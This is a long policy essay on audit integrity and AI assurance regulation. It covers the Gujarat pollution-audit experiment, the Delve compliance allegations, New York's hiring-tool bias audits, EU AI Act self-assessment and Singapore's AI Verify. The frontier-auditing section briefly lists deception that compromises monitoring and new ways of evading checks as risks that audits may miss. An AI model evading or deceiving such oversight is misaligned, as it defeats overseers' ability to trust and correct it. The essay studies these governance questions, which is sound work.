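From 1996, Gujarat's High Court required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Each team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

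Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories could, in practice, shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

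The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers picked about half of them at random and made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
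4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of audits.

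Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules changed who assigned, paid and rechecked them. This matters for any scheme that relies on accrediting testers, because Gujarat's auditors already had certificates.

The plants with the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

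Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. They argue that the parts support each other. If a central fund had paid higher fees without rechecks, auditors could have kept the extra money and reported as before. If the regulator had added rechecks but still let factories choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business.

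Even a modest number of rechecks can be a serious threat to a dishonest auditor. Suppose an auditor invents the readings for ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20% chance of a recheck. The chance that at least one of the ten gets a recheck is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

A government could copy this for AI by assigning testers at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second tester repeat some of the tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than Gujarat's, though. Gujarat's auditors measured things like sulphur dioxide against legal limits, and a second reading ten days later should usually be similar. A chatbot might be running on a different model by then. The second tester would need the same saved version of the application, the same prompts and the same marking software, or a difference in results could make an honest first tester look dishonest.

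### The allegations against Delve

Software companies already pay independent auditors to assess their security. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls for protecting customers' data, such as reviews of who has access to it. Business customers often ask for this report before they buy.

In early 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, an American start-up that automates the preparation for such reports, of selling fake compliance. In *Delve*, a Substack post, DeepDelver described working for one of a few hundred clients that had received an email about their audit reports. According to the email, Delve had exposed the reports in a public spreadsheet, and they were fraudulent.

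IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main claims. DeepDelver alleged in a post that the conclusions of some audits existed before the audit period had ended, and that reports described controls as effective when there was no evidence for them, including controls for logging and for testing the response to a security incident.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to misleading claims*, the company said that independent, licensed auditors test each client's controls and issue the final reports. It also said that clients may choose their own auditor or one from its network, and that standard frameworks naturally lead to standard documents. Delve later called the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context".

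The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has since dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that some clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced that they were moving to competitors. These reactions don't show that the allegations are true, because a client might leave just to protect its own reputation.

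Similar wording in many reports is weak evidence of fraud, since an honest auditor can use a template for companies with similar systems. Conclusions written before the evidence existed would be much harder to explain. Settling the dispute would require the auditors' records of what they tested and when, but a hospital that buys software from one of Delve's clients normally sees only the finished report.

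Even if Delve's account is completely accurate, the auditors in its network have a potential conflict of interest. They get work through Delve, whose clients want to pass quickly, so they have a reason to be lenient, much like the auditors in Gujarat, though this doesn't prove that any of them were.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City tried a legal requirement instead. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose employees for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

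The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although it might then face a lawsuit under other laws.

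For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the published audits in late 2023. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
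| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Employers have a lot of freedom to reach that conclusion. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent the same software and weight its score against other factors in ways applicants can't see. The first gives the score a weight of 40%, with 30% each for experience and an interview, so the law applies. The second gives all three factors equal weight and never uses the score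 to overrule other conclusions, so it doesn't need an audit.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. They can infer little from an employer's silence, as in Dye's model of disclosure. A compulsory audit was supposed to remove this uncertainty, but employers' discretion over who is covered brought it back. The problem was milder in Gujarat, where about 30% of the plants in the study didn't submit an audit in a given year, and some of them said they weren't eligible.

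The published results also look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the New York reports, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that line. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then didn't publish the audit. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

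An employer could have a rational reason to hide a bad audit, because publishing a low ratio gives future plaintiffs useful evidence. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

The researchers chose employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so the study's findings are weaker evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law had been in force for only about four months, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. One employer said it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York because of the law. That is a change in conduct, but nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening were fairer than the software.

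Later evidence suggests that enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

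The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. It also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

The city could close some of these gaps by changing the law. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all the audits in one public place. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would make the audits more meaningful, but it would also give employers with bad results another reason to hide them, so the city would need to know who uses these tools and inspect some of them.

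Illinois has focused on the outcome. Cunningham and Witt (2026), two American lawyers, report that since January 2026 the state has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. An employer there can't defend a discriminatory tool by saying it published an audit. But a rejected applicant still has to find out that the tool discriminated.

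### Compulsory self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act combines self-assessment with legal duties. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and deciding whether someone is creditworthy. For most of these uses, the developer must assess its own system, with no outside body involved, before selling it or putting it into service. The requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer then signs a declaration that the system conforms and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

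This resembles AI Verify, but the developer has much more to lose. It must prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and national authorities can demand to see it. A developer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Giving the authorities misleading information carries a separate fine.

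The documentation has to include test logs and all test reports, with dates and signatures. This would make it riskier for a lender to run a fairness test five times and keep only the best result, which AI Verify allows. The lender's file would be incomplete, and an employee who knew about the other four runs could report it.

Developers can decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But they have to write down their reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and they can't exempt a system that profiles people, as many hiring tools do. A New York employer has no similar duty to explain why it considers its tool exempt.

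Some systems need an outside check. For AI in products like lifts, the rules follow existing product-safety law, which can require inspection by an approved body. Certain biometric systems also need an outside check if the developer hasn't followed official technical standards.

Nobody can yet measure how well this works. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. New York's experience suggests a lot will depend on whether the authorities ask for the files and have staff who can understand them. The public won't be able to read the full documentation, so a rejected borrower will have to rely on the authorities to read it.

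### A proposal for auditing the leading AI developers

The EU's self-assessment route covers particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring by a lender. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models are harder to assess, because each has many models, including some it uses only internally. An auditor can correctly conclude that a company's public chatbot is well protected and still miss a riskier internal model with fewer safeguards.

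*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that auditors examine an AI company as a whole, including its models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. It describes four levels of assurance, with very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and some internal information | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
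| 2. Moderate | Several months | Internal safety documents, samples of training and test logs, and staff across the company | Problems in areas outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, the training data and any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

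The proposal recommends level 1 for every leading developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. When it was published, nobody could carry out level 3 or 4. Its most optimistic estimates were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, and only with heavy investment.

A company that runs AI Verify on its own product doesn't reach even level 1, which requires an outside auditor. Level 1 has serious limits, since the auditor mostly has to believe what the company says about itself. At level 2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use, which readers of the AI Verify sample report can't do.

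The proposal's independence rules would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between the company and the audit firm to wait before starting their new role. An audit firm should not depend on one client for a large part of its income. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. For example, insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or the industry could pay a levy into a common fund.

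*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't choose between these ways of paying, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat results support the general idea of a common fund, but they don't show whether the fund would have helped without the random assignment and the rechecks.

A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since Enron and the other accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineering colleges repeated audits in Gujarat.

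The company's directors would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions. The auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. The summary would tell outsiders much more than the case studies from Singapore's Sandbox do. The auditor could leave out details to protect secrets without hiding an unfavourable conclusion.

Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Others are academics or independent researchers, and not all of the contributors endorse every claim. The possible conflict of interest is a good reason to check the cost estimates against real audits, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

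### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

A level 1 audit might cost a leading developer very little compared with training a model, but $300,000 could be more than a ten-person company has to spend on its whole product. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that small start-ups might abandon a launch if they couldn't afford even a basic audit. Its recommendations apply to leading developers, so they don't solve this problem for a small vendor of hiring software in Singapore.

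For small vendors, random rechecks could be a cheaper way to make tests more trustworthy. Suppose 100 vendors each pay $20,000 for an outside test, and a government agency repeats 20 of the tests at the same price. The rechecks would cost $400,000, or $4,000 per vendor when spread across all 100. Eighty vendors would go through only one test, but any tester that skipped work or hid failures would risk losing its accreditation. The agency would have to choose the 20 itself, after the first tests were complete.

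Secrecy is a more serious obstacle at the higher levels. An auditor who can examine a model's weights or training data could leak them, and a thief could target the auditor instead of the developer. Companies already handle similar risks when they consider buying a competitor. They let a small team see confidential records in a controlled setting and keep that team away from commercial decisions. An AI auditor could likewise work at the developer's offices on monitored computers.

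Engineers are also working on software that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but it does much less to justify keeping out every auditor.

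The shortage of skilled people may be harder to overcome. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety assessments of the leading models. Many other experts own shares in AI companies, so strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. The proposal would let some of them help with narrow technical tasks if they disclosed their shares, but not lead an audit of a company whose shares they held directly. It also suggests training academics, who often have the technical skills already.

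Auditors might also refuse the most important work, because a small firm that approves a powerful system could face claims far larger than its fee if the system later causes a disaster. The proposal recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but protection that is too broad would also shield careless ones.

The UK government tried to build up the AI assurance profession before requiring anyone to use it. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, but acknowledged that outside assurance firms were a relatively small part of this market and faced "numerous barriers to success". The plan included an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills that auditors need.

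The roadmap valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and suggested that it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to the use of AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Like Singapore's IMDA, the British government wanted AI assurance partly because it expected greater confidence in AI to increase its use, and it saw assurance as an industry worth promoting in its own right.

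If auditing grows slowly, many systems will go without an outside check for years. But if audits are required before there are enough competent auditors, many companies would choose the cheapest one they could get. Gujarat's factories were legally required to buy audits, and they could get one for as little as 10,000 rupees, a quarter of the cost of a proper audit at a typical textile plant.

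## Does voluntary testing lead to binding rules or postpone them?

Gujarat made audits compulsory, and many factories bought cheap ones. Singapore instead built the tests and accredited some testers first, leaving any compulsion for later. Defenders expect the voluntary tools to become binding as standards bodies adopt them, buyers write them into contracts and regulators turn them into rules. Critics expect the tools to reduce the pressure for a law, so that it comes years late or never. Economists call this pre-emption. Both could happen in the same country, because a bank regulator might base rules on a voluntary test while nobody does the same for hiring software.

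### When heading off a law helps the public

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves to prevent political action. People who want a law must spend time and money organising and campaigning, and companies can do just enough voluntarily to make that not worth the trouble.

Suppose a law against unfair lending models would give the public protection worth 100, and getting it passed would cost the public 30. If lenders do nothing, the public gains 70 by pressing for the law. If lenders voluntarily provide protection worth 75, the law would add only 25 at a cost of 30, so the public drops the campaign. Pre-empting the law this way leaves both sides better off, because the public ends up with 75 instead of 70 and the lenders avoid the stricter law.

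This depends on the public knowing what the voluntary effort is worth. Write *V* for the value of the law's protection, *c* for the cost of getting it, *s* for the true value of the voluntary effort and *ŝ* for the value the public thinks it has. Then

$$\text{The public drops the campaign if } \hat{s} \ge V - c$$

$$\text{The public is no worse off if } s \ge V - c$$

If the lenders' tests seem to be worth 75 but are really worth 20, the public still drops the campaign and loses 50 compared with having the law. Assurance theater is therefore much more harmful when it pre-empts a law than when it only makes a product look better than it is. The example also assumes that lenders keep testing after the campaign ends, and that the people who would have to campaign are the ones unfair models hurt. Rejected borrowers are usually few and scattered, and may not know that a model rejected them.

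The threat of a law has to be real too. If a campaign cost 150, nobody would start one, and lenders would have no reason to offer anything. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more when membership of conservation groups grew, which the study used as a measure of the threat of regulation. The measure is imperfect, since the same people might also have boycotted polluters or complained to local factories.

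Voluntary action can also do harm when it only delays a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of regulators, companies and activists, shows that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The public might gain from a short delay that produces a better law, but the unfair AI models remain in use in the meantime.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken support for regulation. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about such programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

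As far as outsiders can tell, AI Verify has much less coverage than that, so people who knew how few companies use it would probably still want a law. But a voter who hears a list of famous companies might assume that most of the industry takes part. The experiments were also about pollution, which people understand better than fairness metrics.

### The laws that already apply

Singapore had no general AI law in August 2026 and no immediate plans for one, according to Lim. In October 2025, a member of parliament asked the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) for its plan to regulate AI agents. MDDI (2025) replied that broad laws, including the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act, already cover many of the risks. Parliament had passed the Workplace Fairness Act only that year, and the government planned to bring it into force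 by the end of 2027, so job applicants couldn't yet rely on it.

The data protection law has been used more often. The Personal Data Protection Commission has published its enforcement decisions since 2016, and imposed penalties totalling S$1 million over a data breach at SingHealth, a public healthcare group. IMDA acts as this commission and can penalise a lender for mishandling applicants' data, but not for getting a bad AI Verify report.

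Allen and colleagues note that people who suffer injury or financial loss from an AI system can also sue under ordinary contract and negligence law, though Singapore has no product liability law. These options help a bank whose supplier broke its contract more than they help a rejected borrower, who has no contract with the supplier and little chance of seeing the model.

Most of these laws deal with harm after it happens and don't require a company to test its system first. Medicine is an exception, because the Health Sciences Authority can require developers to register software as a medical device. But the authority also runs a trial scheme for AI software that selected public healthcare institutions develop themselves. Lim describes an exchange in which the institutions avoid licensing and registration if they accept safeguards such as oversight by clinicians, statements about their quality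 systems and notice before they start using the software. In this case assurance has partly replaced a binding rule. That may be reasonable for a hospital using its own software under a regulator's supervision, but it contradicts the expectation that assurance always becomes law.

Parliament legislated quickly in 2024, when it banned certain deepfakes of election candidates even though AI Verify had existed for more than two years. Lim observes that the system moves fastest on harms that citizens can easily see, such as scams and deepfakes. An unfair credit model is much harder to see, because the people it harms receive a refusal and cannot compare it with the decisions other applicants received.

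### How voluntary principles hardened in finance

The best Singaporean example of voluntary measures moving toward binding rules comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. A group that grew to 31 financial institutions then worked with MAS on Veritas, which assesses AI against those principles and is now part of AI Verify. The first version of Veritas, in February 2022, covered only fairness, and a 2023 version added ethics, accountability and transparency.

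MAS began to turn these ideas into formal expectations in late 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records the steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | MAS opens a consultation on draft guidelines |
| 31 January 2026 | The consultation closes |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a handbook and case studies that 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped to write |
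| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the guidelines |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management take effect |
| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on controls over an AI system's life cycle, and on the institution's capabilities, take effect |

The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents. The November draft asked institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess its risks and control it from data management to testing and human oversight, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions* (2025). Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks and have clear responsibility for them. Institutions are also accountable for AI that another company built or runs for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

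These guidelines are firmer than AI Verify but weaker than a law. A bank that ignores MAS guidelines doesn't commit an offence, but MAS considers how well a bank follows them when it assesses the bank's risk. A poor assessment can bring closer supervision, so few banks would treat the guidelines as optional.

Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that the guidelines also leave each institution to work out how best to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. A bank could use AI Verify's tests, its own or an outside firm's. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 about whether AI agents need more guidance.

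The change could be considerable for the lender in the sample report. From October 2028 a supervisor could ask how it tests its models over their life cycle, and the lender would struggle to answer without test records. If it rents the model from a vendor, it has a good reason to demand the vendor's results, including the failed runs.

Finance shows that voluntary principles can harden into firmer expectations, but the process can be slow. MAS took eight years to get from principles to guidelines, and the last expectations will take effect ten years after the principles appeared. Finance is also a favourable case because MAS already supervised these institutions, whereas a vendor that sells hiring software to shops and restaurants has no similar supervisor. MAS could have issued guidelines without Veritas, though the years of shared work probably made them more practical.

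### Does anyone have to use AI Verify?

Singapore does not appear to have a general procurement or sector rule that requires AI Verify or an equivalent test. Lim writes that in some regulated, procurement and contractual settings, companies must show how they tested their systems, but gives no example of a buyer asking for an AI Verify report in a tender.

AI Verify has no pass mark, so a government buyer that required its use would not ensure that the systems it bought worked well. A tender that required only a report would admit the sample lender, whose model is right half the time. To set a pass mark, the buyer would have to specify the test data, the fairness measure and the largest acceptable gap, and so would write most of the standard itself.

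Singapore has already turned a voluntary scheme into a binding rule for a simpler product. In October 2020 its Cyber Security Agency launched a voluntary label for the security of smart devices, with four levels. Since April 2021, Wi-Fi routers on sale in the country have had to meet at least the lowest level, which covers basics such as avoiding a shared default password. Makers can support a claim at that level with their own declaration, so Singapore could make it mandatory without requiring an outside laboratory to test every router. The requirement worked as a rule because whether a router has a unique password is a yes-or-no question. AI Verify would need some equally clear requirements before a government could make them mandatory.

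### What ministers say when members ask for rules

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked when Singapore will regulate AI, and the government has often answered by describing its voluntary tools. The clearest example is an April 2023 exchange, which appears in the Leader of the Opposition's *Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (2023). A member asked which fields the government would regulate first and when. Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, began his answer with the tools already in place, including AI Verify and the Model AI Governance Framework, which companies such as DBS, HSBC, Visa and Microsoft had adopted. The Ministry of Communications and Information also pointed to AI Verify in 2024 when a member asked about risk assessments of AI providers.

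The questions became more pointed in 2026. In February, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, a member asked whether IMDA would make content filters and watermarks compulsory for high-risk tools, and how the ministry would audit AI models. The ministry answered that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" (MDDI, 2026). In August the same member asked whether the ministry would move from voluntary to mandatory requirements where failures would have serious consequences. The ministry began its answer with the voluntary framework for agents that the government released in January (MDDI, 2026).

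The February answer is a fair reason to wait, since a law can't sensibly require a test that doesn't yet work, but it is a less convincing reason to delay every requirement. Accuracy tests for credit models are decades old, so a government waiting for better chatbot tests could still require lenders to measure their models' error rates.

The government has said in general terms what would lead it to regulate. In its updated national AI strategy, it promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". A member quoted this phrase in July when asking MDDI (2026) for the thresholds. In its July answer, and again in a later reply about compulsory disclosures, MDDI listed the factors as how companies deploy the technology, what harms may arise and how effective existing measures are. It gave no numerical threshold.

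By the autumn, ministers sounded more open to firm rules. Josephine Teo wrote on 17 September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, with its thousands of standards and regulations. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote. Lee (2026) reports in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* that she listed AI Verify among the work Singapore had already done. The government had cited the toolkit in 2023 when a member asked for a timetable for rules, and now cited it as groundwork for a stricter regime.

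Other announcements followed within weeks. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). On 6 October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported Teo as saying that stronger safeguards were under study. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, told parliament that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners, as AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026) reports. These plans don't yet set a minimum safety standard that a company could break today.

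Teo has also said that Singapore may start with a voluntary transparency framework for labels that would tell people how to use AI products properly, see how well it works, and then decide whether to make anything compulsory. This plan is sensible if someone measures the results.

### What a mapping to a foreign standard does

AI Verify could also become more binding abroad if other countries accepted its results. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in October 2023. Another mapping links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI.

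A mapping shows which items in two documents address similar topics. One item in NIST's framework, for example, is to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, so it is matched with AI Verify's fairness test. A company that has completed one can see which parts of the other it may already have evidence for, and avoid repeating the work.

But a mapping only compares documents and doesn't show whether a company meets their requirements. Suppose a foreign standard has 40 requirements and a mapping links AI Verify's checks to 30 of them. A company that can answer Yes to the checks for 20 of those 30 has some evidence on half of the standard. Someone would still have to decide whether that evidence is good enough, and the company would have to address the other 20 requirements.

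The two documents also differ in kind from AI Verify. NIST's framework is voluntary, so following it does not put a company in compliance with any American law. ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate, but only after an outside certifier has examined how the whole organisation manages AI, including its internal audits and management reviews. AI Verify covers one system at a time, so a lender could complete every check for its credit model and still be far from ready for the certificate.

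Mutual recognition goes further, because one government agrees to accept tests done in another country. Lim says work towards this with the United States is under way, and warns that assurance "is worth little if no one else honours it". A foreign regulator would have little reason to accept a vendor's test of its own product when the vendor chose the data and the measure. It might accept a test by a firm whose competence Singapore has checked, so the accreditation programme for testers is a more promising basis for recognition than the toolkit.

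Singapore also helps write the international standards. Allen and colleagues describe a national technical committee that takes part in the working groups of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. Singapore has contributed to that committee's draft standard on testing generative AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Such a standard could settle how testers should choose prompts, score answers and report results, which would help with disagreements like the one the three government institutes had when they tested the same model.

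International standards are also voluntary, but they often become the basis for law. Under World Trade Organization rules, members should generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If another country later requires tests of chatbots, it may well start from a standard that Singapore helped write. Singapore's testing methods could therefore become binding abroad before they become binding in Singapore.

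### Influence in South-East Asia

Allen and colleagues see the influence of Singapore's approach in the guide to AI governance and ethics that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued in early 2024. The guide resembles Singapore's framework and is also voluntary.

The guide has not stopped ASEAN members from legislating. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, less than two years after the guide appeared, and Lim notes that binding rules are emerging in several parts of the region. Voluntary guidance may have delayed laws elsewhere in ASEAN, but those countries also had other reasons to wait, including a shortage of specialists and a wish to attract investment.

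ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which governments planned to sign in late 2026, could lead to wider use of Singapore's tests. Its provisions on AI are non-binding, but it also deals with common standards. Lim thinks the agreement could help countries accept each other's tests if the final text covers AI testing. If it doesn't, companies may face duplicate audits and competing labels.

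### Which account fits the record?

AI Verify has not become binding in four and a half years. Experience in finance supports the idea that voluntary tools can become binding, but the regulator there already had strong powers. There is less evidence that AI Verify delayed a law. Ministers have cited it when members of parliament asked for rules, but politicians who have already decided not to legislate will naturally mention what the government is doing instead. Clear examples of a company using AI Verify to argue against a law are hard to find.

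Singapore had also chosen light regulation before AI Verify existed, for reasons that would apply without the toolkit. The pre-emption model fits this history rather badly. In the model, companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, but in Singapore the government built the toolkit and invited companies to use it. The toolkit may have made it easier for the government to defend a choice it preferred anyway, which is a smaller effect than preventing a law.

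The ministry's criteria create a different risk of delay. The ministry says the effectiveness of existing measures will help decide whether to regulate, but companies don't have to send it their AI Verify reports, and nobody has measured whether the toolkit makes systems fairer. Without that information, the ministry can't show that voluntary testing has failed, and the voluntary stage could continue simply because nobody knows whether testing works.

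The government could avoid this by announcing in advance what would count as failure. It might say that if fewer than half of the vendors of hiring software have published independent test results by the end of 2028, testing will become compulsory for all of them. Vendors would have a reason to act before the deadline, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model, and the public would know when to expect a law if too few did.
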